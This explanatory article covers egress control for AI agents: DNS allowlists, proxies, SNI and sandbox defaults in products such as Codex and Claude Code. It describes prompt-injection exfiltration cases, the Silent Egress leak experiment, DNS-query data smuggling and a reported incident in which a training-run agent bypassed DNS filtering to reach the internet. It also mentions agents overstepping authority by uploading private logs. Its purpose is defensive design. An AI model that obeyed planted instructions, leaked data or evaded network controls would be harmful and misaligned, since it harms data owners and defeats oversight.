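# Egress control for AI agents: restricting where automated agents can send files

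## What an upload by an agent looks like on the network

Egress control means deciding which outside destinations a program may send data to. Egress is traffic that leaves a controlled environment, such as an office network or a single container in a data centre. Organisations restrict it mainly to keep confidential files from leaving. Most of the tools they use (firewalls, filtering proxies, rules on name lookups) are much older than language models, but the kind of program that sends the traffic has changed.

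An agent here is a language model that acts through tools. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a command shell, a browser, or a client for a service's API (application programming interface, the set of requests a service accepts from other programs). The model only produces text. To upload a file, it writes a command or a structured request, and a tool carries it out with whatever network access and credentials the tool has. On the network, the agent's upload is therefore an ordinary browser or script upload, and it can look exactly like one an employee made from the same machine.

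A destination has three parts: the service, the account within that service, and the operation performed there. Suppose a company keeps its documents at a storage service called files.example. Uploading a file to the company's account and uploading it to a stranger's account involve different destinations, even though the domain name is the same. Reading a document and overwriting it also involve different destinations, because the operations differ. Most problems with egress control arise because a domain name only partly identifies the service and doesn't identify the account or operation at all.

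### Why a file goes to the wrong place

One reason is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as instructions. A model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page or file as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions the user authorized.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix an issue filed on GitHub, the code-hosting service. The attacker who filed the issue claims in it that a script fails, and asks the reader to run the script and supply the output. Codex has to read the issue to do its job. When it then runs the script, the script sends the latest commit (the most recent recorded change to the code) to an outside web server. The attacker can do this without breaking into any system, as long as they can file an issue.

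As of May 2026, Codex's cloud version turned internet access off by default once the agent took over, although the setup scripts that run beforehand had full access. A customer who turned access on could restrict it to a list of domains, and could also limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the HTTP methods meant for reading. Either restriction would stop this upload, because the outside server is not on OpenAI's preset list of common development domains and the script sends its data with POST. The developer Simon Willison, who discussed the same example when the feature launched in June 2025, thought this approach sensible.

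The Codex example was written for teaching, but people do plant such text. In April 2026 Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* described ten cases that the security company Forcepoint had found in web content. Some were close to harmless, such as an instruction to credit a particular consultant with the page's content, but another was a request for a secret API key. In October, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the firm Forever Security found a file on a customer's computer with planted instructions for agents to install malware and send out session tokens, the credentials that keep a user logged in. The researchers reproduced the attack on Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

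Companies as well as criminals may send agents prompts for local data. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba Cloud would stop this practice, which had been part of its anti-abuse measures.

It is less clear how often files leave this way. Forcepoint counted planted texts, not victims, and Forever Security says it stopped the attack it reported before any meaningful damage.

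An agent can also send a file to the wrong place by mistake. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot cloud agent lists "surprising behavior" as a cause of leaks separate from malicious instructions. For example, an agent that has to share a long error log with a colleague, but hasn't been told where the company keeps such files, might upload it to a public text-sharing site, as thousands of forum posts in its training data recommend. Or it might find two sets of storage credentials on the machine and use the employee's personal ones.

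An agent may also exceed its authority while pursuing a legitimate task. It has enough information to know that a step is off limits, but takes it anyway because the task seems to require it. For example, an agent repairing a failing build might upload private logs to an outside service after the internal debugging service rejects its request. Better information would have prevented the mistake with the error log, but it would do little here because the agent already had the information it needed.

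These cases look the same on the network. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* makes this point about conventional security logs, which record that a process started or that something attempted a connection, but leave defenders to work out why. OpenAI's remedy is to export records from the agent itself, including user prompts, tool approvals and the network proxy's decisions. These records help an investigator afterwards, but they are less useful to an enforcement point, the component that allows or refuses a request. It normally has little information beyond the request itself, so it has to judge the destination.

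### One upload, step by step

Suppose the agent's shell runs a program that uploads a customer list to files.example over HTTPS. HTTPS is HTTP, the web's ordinary protocol, sent over a connection that TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts.

The program starts with a host name and needs a numerical IP address, so it queries a resolver, a server that looks names up in the Domain Name System (DNS). The query contains the host name but nothing about the file, the account or what the program will do once connected. Traditional DNS queries travel in plaintext, so anyone on the path can read them. Newer encrypted forms hide them from the network, though the resolver still receives the name.

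Next the program opens a connection to the address, by default on port 443. The address stays visible because routers need it to deliver the packets, but it may not show which site the program is contacting. The internet standard *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, March 2026) notes that many servers host several domains on one address and that private sites can sit behind a shared provider.

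A server that hosts several sites at one address must present the right certificate before it has received any request. Server Name Indication (SNI), defined in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Extensions* (Eastlake, 2011), lets the server choose the certificate by having the client send the host name it wants in its opening message, the "client hello". The field holds a full DNS name, never a bare IP address. The standard recommends that clients send it but does not require it. The client supplies the name itself, which matters for any control that relies on it.

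SNI usually travels unencrypted. TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts most of the rest of the handshake, including the server's certificate. Rescorla and colleagues call the plaintext SNI perhaps the most sensitive information still exposed, and their standard, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), encrypts it too. The service provider publishes an encryption key, and the client uses it to encrypt its real hello inside an outer one that carries only innocuous values, such as the provider's public name. An observer can then tell which provider the client is contacting, but not which of that provider's sites. This improves privacy but makes it harder for a company to filter on SNI.

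Once the handshake is complete, the program sends its HTTP request through the encrypted connection. The request begins with a method and a path. Fielding (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, defines the methods that matter here:

- GET asks the server to transfer a copy of something to the client.
- POST asks the server to process the enclosed content in whatever way that resource handles it.
- PUT asks the server to create or replace a resource with the enclosed content.

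An upload normally uses POST or PUT. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE count as "safe", meaning that the client requests no change on the server. One stated purpose of the distinction is to let client software restrict the automated use of unsafe methods while it handles untrusted content, and Codex's method setting does roughly this for an agent. But a safe request can still carry data out. Fielding warns that a web address built from user input may expose sensitive information, and notes that most servers log the requests they receive. A rule that permits only safe methods therefore stops ordinary file uploads, but an agent can still send data through narrower channels such as the web address.

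After the method and path come the headers, short labelled fields that describe the request. They repeat the host name, give the content type, and usually carry a credential, such as a password, API key or token. At many services the credential determines which account the file lands in. An inspector who can read the credential still needs a record of which keys or account identifiers belong to the company, because a key is only a string of characters.

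The body comes last and contains the customer list. Encryption hides the content but does little to hide the size, so an observer can see that forty megabytes went out at three in the morning, but not what they contained.

To read any part of the HTTP request, a company needs TLS termination, in which a proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and re-encrypts it before sending it to the destination. The agent's tools must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real server's. Without decryption, a proxy cannot tell a read from a write. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), a personal blog post about Codex's command-line version, describes an example from June 2026 in which Codex's read-only network mode switches off SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because the proxy cannot look inside the encrypted tunnel to check that the operation is a read.

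The table sets out what each step exposes, assuming an observer on the path between the agent's machine and the service.

| Step | Without TLS termination | With TLS termination at a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Host name, unless the client uses encrypted DNS | The same |
| Connection | IP address and port | The same |
| TLS handshake | Host name in the SNI; with ECH, only the provider's public name | Host name; if the proxy does not support ECH, a client that offers it must retry without it or fail |
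| Method and path | Nothing | Whether the request is a GET, POST or PUT, and the full path |
| Headers and credentials | Nothing | All headers, including the key or token |
| Body | Approximate size and timing | The file, unless the sender encrypted it beforehand |

The name, the address and the SNI help to identify the service. The operation is visible only after decryption, and so is the account, unless the service puts the customer's name in the host name. An organisation that does not decrypt its agents' traffic can therefore usually control only the service, which is one of the three parts of a destination.

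### What each control decides on

Four common kinds of control act on different parts of an upload. A DNS allowlist filters by domain name alone, using a resolver that answers only for approved names. A forward proxy, which makes outbound connections on a client's behalf, filters each connection by host and, where it terminates TLS, also by method, path, headers and body. A cloud access security broker (CASB), which finds, monitors and restricts the use of cloud services, filters activity inside a service by user, action, account and content. A zero-trust network access (ZTNA) broker controls whether an authenticated identity may connect to one named application.

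### Five test uploads

The same five uploads serve as a test for every control. In each, an agent working for a company tries to send out the customer list. A perfect control would block four and allow one. Allowing that one matters as much as blocking the others, since disconnecting the network would stop all five but also block legitimate work.

1. The agent uploads the list to a file-sharing site that nobody at the company has approved. The Codex example has this shape, with a web server in place of the file-sharing site.

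2. The agent uploads the list to the company's own account at a storage service that the company has approved. This is legitimate work, and the control should allow it.

3. The agent uploads the list to a stranger's account at that same storage service. The name, the address and the SNI can all match those of the legitimate upload, because the two accounts are tenants, separate customers within one shared service. It has happened in a demonstration: The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reported in January 2026 that security researchers had moved a user's file into another customer's account through an approved domain.

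4. The agent sends the list to an unapproved API through a tool server outside its sandbox. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system limits the files and hosts that a program can reach, and a tool server is a separate program that performs actions for the agent, for example over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the sandbox in Claude Code wraps the tool that runs shell commands, together with any programs those commands start. OpenAI described similar coverage for local Codex in June 2026. A tool server that somebody launched separately is not one of those programs, so it falls outside the restriction unless somebody sandboxes it too (Anthropic's software can do this).

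5. A hosted agent, one that runs on its vendor's computers, uploads the list from there. The agent got the file through a connection to the company's mailbox or document store, and the upload never touches the company's network. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* recalls an earlier attack of this kind, in which researchers at the security company Radware showed that mailbox data could leave directly from OpenAI's cloud, out of sight of the customer's own defences.

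## Why the check must sit outside the agent

A control that passes the five-upload test has to refuse some requests, and someone has to choose which component refuses them. The simplest choice is the agent itself, with a line added to its instructions that forbids sending customer data outside the company. The argument against relying on that line has three premises.

1. Planted text can manipulate an agent, and an agent can also go wrong without any attacker.
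2. A check that the agent performs on its own conduct shares this weakness.
3. A check that some other component performs works only if every path to the outside passes through it.

If these premises hold, the check belongs at an enforcement point that the agent can neither alter nor avoid. Security engineers usually add that this point should apply default deny, a policy under which the agent can reach nothing unless a rule permits it. Default deny needs a separate argument, given below, because a well-placed check could also allow everything except known bad sites.

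### How well an agent guards itself

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four researchers at eBay, measured how often a planted instruction makes an agent send out a secret. The test agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model run on the researchers' own hardware. It fetched any web page the user mentioned and added the page's text to the model's context, the text the model works from. The researchers put a secret in the same context and had the user ask for a summary of a page. That page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled.

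One experiment tested whether instructions planted in a web page could make an agent leak a secret. The tests varied the position of the instruction (title, description, body or link text), its delivery (directly or through redirects) and the form of the leak (one request, or four requests with a piece of the secret in each). Each of the 16 combinations had 30 runs. At least one request reached the collecting server in 423 of these 480 runs and in none of the 120 control runs with clean pages, so the planted text almost certainly caused the leaks. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user looked harmless, so a company that screened only its agents' written answers would have missed nearly all of them.

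Lan and colleagues then took one combination in which every attack had succeeded and added defences to it, with 30 runs per condition.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the secret | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
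| Warning and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Blocklist of suspicious addresses and paths | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on the request | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist row is the clearest evidence for the second premise. The planted text fooled the agent into trying to send the secret every time, just as it had with no defence. The secret never got out, because the code that carries out requests compared the host name with a list of four permitted domains, and text on a web page cannot change the result of that comparison. The warning in the system prompt cut the leaks from 30 runs to 20. Adding the tags cut them to 17, which is too close to 20 to mean much with samples of this size.

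I wouldn't carry the percentages over to other agents, and neither do the researchers.

The experiment used one small model, a bare system prompt and a secret in plain view, a set-up that Lan and colleagues say favours the attacker. They also call their success rates a lower bound, because their planted texts were simple. The set-up may therefore overstate the risk while the simple texts understate it, and the experiment can't show which effect would be stronger for a larger model. The allowlist's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was off the list, as in test upload 1. The same allowlist would not stop test upload 3, in which the stranger's account is at a permitted service.

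The results for the two content filters are hard to interpret. Both filters act on a request after the agent has produced it, so they shouldn't change how often the agent tries. Yet attempts fell to 23.3% with one and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when a filter checks for them, but nothing in their description of the filter would let the model know it is there. If the agent made no attempts, the filter had nothing to stop, so its result of zero is not evidence that it works.

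Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to detect. At least one request reached the server in 238 of the 240 single-request runs and in 185 of the 240 split-secret runs, though the whole secret may not have arrived in all of those 185. The share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. A filter that judges each request in isolation may therefore miss a secret sent in pieces. Lan and colleagues propose correlating requests across a session and limiting their rate. Their figure of 15.8% for the first three requests is unreliable because, by their own definition, it includes every run that leaked in the first request and so cannot be lower than 26.3%.

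An agent that outsiders can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks, so the check should sit outside it. Some network engineers will object by citing the end-to-end argument, a 1984 design principle often summarised as "keep the network dumb". In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) reply that the principle is narrower than that summary and places a function at the endpoint when only the endpoint can perform it correctly and completely. In egress control the endpoint is the agent, which does not meet that condition.

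A check outside the agent can still fail. A second model that screens the agent's requests may be misled by the same text as the agent if it reads the same web page or the agent's own explanation of why it needs the upload. Human approval is also an outside check, but users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). A domain allowlist is cruder, but it checks only the destination domain, so persuasive text doesn't affect its decision.

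### Every path has to pass through the check

The relevant principle is complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named it in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. Tran and colleagues trace the networking version to Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks. Its designers' central argument was that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point.

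Setting environment variables is the easiest way to direct an agent's traffic to a proxy, but it doesn't force the agent to use the proxy. An environment variable is a named value that a program inherits from whatever started it. By convention, many programs check certain variables for a proxy's address, so setting them works for most common tools and takes only a minute. In June 2026, the developer simedw pointed out in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* that an agent can change these variables, or run a program that ignores them and connects directly.

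The fix is to remove the direct route. simedw's next design put the agent on an internal container network with no route to the outside, and connected the proxy to both that network and the internet. This still left gaps through name lookups, services on the host machine, other ports on the proxy, and IPv6, the newer addressing system, which rules written for IPv4 don't cover. The production version closes these gaps with firewall rules that let the agent reach only the proxy's address, on a single port. The environment variables remain only so that programs can find the proxy without extra configuration.

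The proxy can distinguish one request to a permitted service from another, which the firewall can't do. But the proxy can only check traffic it receives, so the firewall is needed to guarantee that traffic goes there.

### Claude Code's sandbox, step by step

Claude Code's sandbox applies the same idea on a developer's own machine. Suppose the agent attempts test upload 1 from its shell with the sandbox on.

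1. Claude Code starts the shell command inside a boundary that the operating system enforces. On Linux the command gets its own network namespace, a private set of network connections, which has no link to the real network. On macOS the built-in Seatbelt framework blocks connections other than the one to Claude Code's proxy.
2. The shell command starts an upload program, which inherits the limits.
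3. The remaining way out is a socket, a channel between processes, which leads to the proxy. The proxy runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox, where the confined program can't reconfigure it.
4. The proxy compares the requested host name, which the client supplies, with the list of allowed domains. That list starts empty. The file-sharing site isn't on it, so the connection waits for a decision, or fails at once if the company has made the list strict.

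Claude Code also sets the proxy environment variables. A program that ignores them can bypass the proxy if nothing else restricts the network, but inside the sandbox it gets an error. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, most database drivers and plain ssh, a remote login tool, can't connect even to permitted hosts because they don't use the proxy. This is a nuisance for developers, but it means that incompatible programs fail instead of bypassing the restrictions.

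Even if the agent can't avoid an enforcement point, the control is weak if the agent can edit the enforcement point's settings. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to Claude Code's configuration files, even in folders where the agent may otherwise write. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, describes a similar protection for Codex's configuration directory. File and network restrictions also depend on each other in other ways. For example, a confined command might alter a file that an unconfined program later runs with full network access. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful changes of this kind remain possible in Codex, and it relies on the model's training as a further defence.

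Claude Code also has documented exceptions to complete mediation. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The permission mode determines whether a person, a classifier or nobody reviews that request. Administrators can disable these retries. In the mode that skips permission prompts, sandboxed commands can also reach hosts that aren't on the list, unless the user or administrator has locked the list. Test upload 4 still bypasses the sandbox through its tool server.

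### When the sandbox does not start

Claude Code's sandbox can enforce restrictions only when it is running, and as of October 2026 it was off by default. It needs two extra packages on Linux and doesn't run on native Windows. If a user turns it on but it can't start because a package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, *Sandboxing*, described the same fallback and said that Claude Code shows a warning first.

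If its sandbox is unavailable, Claude Code runs without it by default, which engineers call failing open. This lets a developer with a missing package keep working, but a company may believe that all its machines are sandboxed when some are not. An administrator can prevent this by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true, which makes Claude Code fail closed by exiting at startup if the sandbox is unavailable.

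The software platform GitLab also uses Anthropic's sandbox software for its own agents. As of December 2026, if the sandbox couldn't start, GitLab likewise still ran the agent's job, with no network policy and a warning in the log. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes such a job fail instead. Even with that setting on, GitLab doesn't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image, because the setting detects the sandbox program, and a custom image can supply its own copy of that program.

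Codex has a stricter default. According to OpenAI's November account, its built-in profile for working in a code repository disables network access for commands. Defaults differ between products and change between versions, and a settings file only records what somebody intended, so a company would do well to attempt a forbidden connection from inside each agent's environment and confirm that it fails.

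### Refusing by default

The separate case for default deny is mainly that its mistakes are easier to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a system which grants explicit permissions tends to fail by refusing something legitimate, and somebody soon notices and complains. A system that lists what it forbids tends to fail by allowing something it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed for a long time. Anyone can also create a new internet destination in minutes, and a list of bad sites can't include servers that didn't exist when it was written.

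The blocklist in *Silent Egress* stopped every attempt, but this may have depended on the name the attacker chose. It looked for bare numerical addresses, domain endings with a poor reputation and telltale words in the path, and the test server's path in the paper's examples contains one of those words. The allowlist refused every domain that wasn't on it, whatever name the attacker chose.

Default deny also blocks some legitimate work. Codex's offline profile, for example, blocks the download of software packages, which many programming tasks need. Test upload 2 fails under default deny until somebody writes a rule allowing uploads to the company's storage account. Tran and colleagues propose making such rules narrow and temporary. Each task would receive a capability, which is a revocable grant that specifies the destination, the type of data and the purpose of the transfer. A trusted authority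 would issue the capability, and the agent couldn't forge one or claim one for itself. They say that how finely to divide such grants is an open research question.

### Oversharing with an approved party

Tran and colleagues argue that connectivity rules can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved endpoint but can't stop it from oversharing with an approved one. Suppose a company uses an outside service to send its newsletters. The service needs only names and email addresses, but the agent uploads the whole customer list, including purchase histories and notes from support calls. The company has then disclosed data it shouldn't have, even though the agent used the correct service, account and operation.

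Tran and colleagues propose combining fixed rules with context-aware ones. They borrow the concept of contextual integrity from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who judges a transfer of information by the roles of the sender and recipient, the person the information concerns, its type and the terms under which it is shared. For instance, it may be appropriate to send medical details to a health application but not to a restaurant-booking service. They want to turn norms like this into a test that an enforcement point runs on every transfer.

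In one design, a separate program called a sidecar runs next to each agent and intercepts its messages and requests. A control plane, which the agent can't reach, supplies the policies. The sidecar sends clear-cut requests to an engine that applies fixed rules, and those that depend on purpose or sensitivity to a context-aware engine. The request is then allowed, partly redacted, refused or referred to a person.

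Tran and colleagues present a reference design without measurements, and it partly brings back the weakness it is meant to remove. The design depends on judging the purpose of a request and the sensitivity of the data. They criticise earlier defences for leaving such judgments to a model, but their own control plane includes a list of approved models for the context-aware engine. They concede that an attacker could get a forbidden transfer approved by manipulating the context that the agent supplies. It would be safer to apply the fixed rules to every request and let the context-aware engine block transfers that the rules permit, but never approve ones they forbid. An attacker who fooled the engine could then make only the transfers that the allowlist already permits.

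Another option is to base the check on context that the agent doesn't supply. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a sandbox that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, released in October as a developer preview for recent Macs. Shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic pass through four checkpoints, which share one policy engine and one history. The engine blocks anything that no rule permits. Because the history covers all four checkpoints, a rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file from a customer-data folder, whichever tool it used. The rule depends on the actions the checkpoints recorded, so a misleading explanation from the agent doesn't change the result.

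Such a rule would stop test upload 1, and it would stop test upload 2 unless somebody wrote an exception for the company's own storage. But if a user grants the agent direct access to a file, reading that file doesn't pass through the policy engine or appear in the history. Leaving sensitive files off the direct-access list closes this gap, because the agent then has to go through a checkpoint to read them. Marc Brooker of AWS also acknowledges that checkpoints that interpret whole programming languages contain far more code than a list of domains, and that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy.

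## DNS allowlists: deciding by name

A list of permitted domain names is one of the simplest egress policies to write, and a company can enforce it before the agent opens any connection. With a DNS allowlist, a program that looks up an unapproved name gets no address, so an ordinary upload fails at the lookup.

In March 2026, the US standards agency NIST replaced its 2013 advice on DNS with the *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide*. In it, Rose, Liu and Gibson (2026) describe the resolver as a security control as well as a directory. They point out that almost every device already uses DNS, so a filter at the resolver protects all of them, whatever software they run.

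### How a resolver applies a policy

A DNS query contains a name and a record type, which specifies the kind of information the client wants. Type A asks for an IPv4 address and AAAA for an IPv6 address. MX asks which servers accept a domain's mail, and TXT asks for free text that the domain's owner has published. A resolver with an allowlist handles each query in this order:

1. It compares the name and the record type with its rules.
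2. If no rule permits the combination, it refuses. According to Rose and colleagues, filtering resolvers generally reply NXDOMAIN, meaning that the name doesn't exist, and can log the query.
3. If a rule permits the combination, the resolver looks for a recent answer in its cache, a store of earlier replies.
4. If the cache has no answer, the resolver forwards the query to another resolver or asks the domain's own name servers, and then replies to the client.

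Some resolver software can complete the outside lookup first and then apply the policy to the answer. If the policy blocks the name, the client gets no answer, but the name has already left the network and may have carried data with it. For egress control, the resolver has to check the name before forwarding the query.

An agent that receives NXDOMAIN may also conclude that it misspelled the name and try others. The resolver's log is therefore better evidence of a refusal than the agent's account of what went wrong.

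Many resolvers read their rules from a response policy zone (RPZ), a set of DNS records that tell the resolver how to treat queries for names in any domain, for example by returning the real answer or NXDOMAIN. Resolvers can copy an RPZ from a central server and update it automatically, so security companies use RPZs to distribute lists of malicious domains. Rose and colleagues mostly discuss blocklists of this kind. To build an allowlist instead, a company adds an exception for each approved name and a final entry that refuses everything else.

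Their advice for industrial equipment is closer to what an agent needs. They suggest a highly restricted DNS firewall that limits each device to the systems it needs to work. An agent that reads one document store and calls one model also needs few destinations, whereas an employee's laptop may need thousands.

A company also has to choose where to apply the rules. A single filter close to the internet can serve the whole network, so it costs less, but it may be hard to tell which machine made a query. Filters close to the clients can attribute each query to a machine. That may still not be enough when an agent runs on an employee's laptop, because the agent and the employee share an address and either could have made the query.

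With a managed service, a provider does much of this work. Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, for example, allows or blocks queries by domain for networks inside Amazon's cloud. HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access*, a repost of an AWS guide, recommends pairing it with a firewall that filters on the SNI. Rose and colleagues note that cloud resolvers scale well, but that companies using them give up some confidentiality, wait longer for replies and find it harder to trace queries to their source.

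If the filtering service goes down, some resolvers fall back to ordinary lookups, and the allowlist stops applying until the service returns. *Encrypted DNS Implementation Guidance* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), tells federal agencies to disable settings that could make an internal resolver bypass the approved service. A company that disables this fallback can keep DNS working when the first resolver fails by adding a second one with the same rules.

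### One policy, five requests

Suppose a company's policy lets its agent look up files.example, the company's storage service, and any name under packages.example, which supplies software packages. The resolver answers A and AAAA queries for these names and refuses all other queries.

| What the agent's program does | What the resolver does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the A record of files.example | Finds an exact match and returns an address | The upload can begin |
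| Asks for the A record of dropzone.example, an unapproved file-sharing site | Finds no rule and returns NXDOMAIN | The upload fails |
| Asks for the AAAA record of eu.packages.example | Matches the wildcard *.packages.example and returns an address | The download can begin |
| Asks for the TXT record of files.example | Finds the name but not the record type, and refuses | The program gets no text, which an upload doesn't need |
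| Connects straight to 203.0.113.7 | Receives no query | The connection goes ahead unless another control blocks it |

The approved name files.example may be an alias for a name at a content delivery network, a company that serves other firms' files from its own machines. If the resolver checks every name in the chain, the upload will fail until somebody approves the second name too. Checking only the first name avoids this, but it lets the owner of files.example choose which servers the name leads to.

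The wildcard saves the company from listing every regional server, but products interpret wildcards differently. In DNS itself, *.packages.example covers names at any depth below packages.example but not packages.example itself. Some filters cover only one level, and others include the parent. A wildcard can also cover far more than the company intended. The guide that HKU SPACE reposted warns that a rule for everything under amazonaws.com also allows public storage buckets and other endpoints hosted on AWS. It recommends private connections to the AWS services an agent needs and a list of specific names for everything else.

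Restricting DNS record types blocks lookups that an upload doesn't need. TXT records, for instance, can hold text the domain owner chooses, so they can carry much more data than an address can. The restriction can also block HTTPS records, the DNS records where websites usually publish their keys for Encrypted Client Hello (ECH). A client that can't get this record normally connects without ECH, which leaves the host name readable for other controls. Rose and colleagues say that a filtering service should be able to analyse every record type.

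The main weakness of a DNS allowlist is that an agent can bypass it by connecting directly to an IP address, such as 203.0.113.7. The resolver controls which addresses it gives out, but not which addresses a program connects to, and an agent can also find an address in a web page, a settings file or the notes from an earlier task. The fix is to block every address that the policy hasn't approved, which requires a way to list the approved ones.

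### Why a fixed list of addresses is not enough

A firewall with a fixed list of addresses works well for a server that the company runs itself at a permanent address. Cloud services are harder because their operators keep adding and retiring machines. Each DNS record has a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds for which a client may reuse the answer. Rose and colleagues recommend between 30 minutes and a day for most records, but mention load-balancing systems that use 60 seconds or less. At worst, a list typed in by hand could be out of date within minutes, and legitimate uploads would then fail.

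Unrelated services also share addresses, so a firewall rule that permits one site at a content delivery network may permit many other customers' sites. An administrator tired of updating the list might permit the provider's whole address range. That would keep the uploads working, but an attacker could rent a server in the same range.

### Linking a name to its addresses

Name-aware network policies solve the maintenance problem by building the address rules from DNS answers. Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends them for agents on Kubernetes, which runs programs in groups of containers called pods. His example uses Cilium, a networking program for Kubernetes, to let the agent's pod contact one model service, which the policy identifies by host name, as well as the cluster's DNS resolver and a gateway that relays the agent's tool calls.

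When the pod contacts the model service, the policy works as follows.

1. The pod sends a DNS query. Cilium intercepts it and checks the name against the policy's DNS rule.
2. The cluster's resolver returns one or more addresses. Cilium reads them from the reply and records that they belong to the permitted name.
3. Cilium adds those addresses to the pod's permitted destinations, on port 443 only, and passes the reply on.
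4. The pod opens a connection. Cilium finds the address among the permitted ones and lets the packets through.
5. After the TTL runs out, Cilium can remove the address once no connection is using it.

A connection to 203.0.113.7 now fails because no permitted lookup returned that address. The administrator never has to enter an address, and the rules update when the service's address changes.

The check in step 4 still compares addresses. If dropzone.example shares an address with the model service, the pod can reach it without looking up its name. Closing this gap requires a control that reads the host name inside the connection, such as an SNI filter.

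Rose and colleagues note that some clients don't strictly obey TTLs. If the policy removes an old address promptly, a client still using it loses a legitimate connection. If the policy keeps the address longer, it may allow connections to another customer's server, because the cloud provider may have reassigned the address.

Support for name-aware rules varied among the large cloud providers in late 2026, according to Narasimha:

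- Microsoft's Kubernetes service offered them as a paid add-on, and Microsoft warned that performance might suffer above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod.
- Google's service accepted at most 50 addresses for each name, which could be too few for a service with a large pool of servers.
- Amazon's built-in network policies did not support them, so customers had to install Cilium or force the traffic through a proxy.

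All three also offered private connections to their model services, so a policy can permit a private address instead of a public one.

Narasimha reports no measurements, so his paper supports the logic of the design but doesn't show how often it fails in practice. The DNS rule in his example policy matches every name, so the pod can't connect to unapproved sites but can still send DNS queries about them. Limiting the rule to the few names the pod needs would close this gap.

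### A query can carry data out

If a resolver forwards queries for arbitrary names, a program can leak data through it even when the firewall blocks every direct connection. The program includes the data in a domain name and looks the name up. When the resolver has no cached answer, the query normally reaches the domain's name servers. Anyone who owns a domain can run its name servers and read the names in the queries they receive.

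A DNS name can hold at most 253 characters, so the customer list would need many queries, but an API key fits in one. For detection, Rose and colleagues suggest looking for hosts that send unusually many queries, for unusual or changing patterns, for random-looking names, and for names under domains already known to be malicious. A leak of the whole list would probably trigger at least one of these checks, but a single query containing a key might not.

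An allowlist of exact names is a more direct fix. The resolver forwards only names that the company listed in advance, so the agent can put almost no data of its own in a query. Wildcards let it send more, because the resolver will forward any name below the approved domain to that domain's name servers. This poses little risk if a trusted supplier runs all of those servers, but some services let customers run name servers for their own subdomains.

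Business Standard reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that on 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline used a gap in DNS filtering to communicate with an outside chatbot. OpenAI then restricted the environment's DNS queries to a short list of domains and record types. It also added blocking at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and began deploying more DNS monitoring.

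Two layers help because a mistake in one doesn't let traffic out. In an environment that should be offline, for example, the resolver can refuse unapproved names while a firewall blocks the resolver from reaching the internet.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Uploading a customer list can take seconds, so even a much faster response to the alert would have come too late to prevent such a leak.

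After the incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause has since ended. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that training had restarted on 1 October with internet access barred (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

Before restarting training, OpenAI had its own agents test the new defences and repaired the further weaknesses they found. In a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

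The September incident also involved a model in development. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that such models may not have finished their safety training. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often a released agent would do the same.

### Lookups that go to another resolver

A DNS allowlist affects only programs that use the company's resolver. The operating system normally sends lookups there, but Rose and colleagues point out that browsers and other applications can contain their own DNS client, which ignores the system's settings. In April 2024, CISA warned that recent versions of Firefox would send lookups to outside providers by default. An agent that can run shell commands might also change the system's settings.

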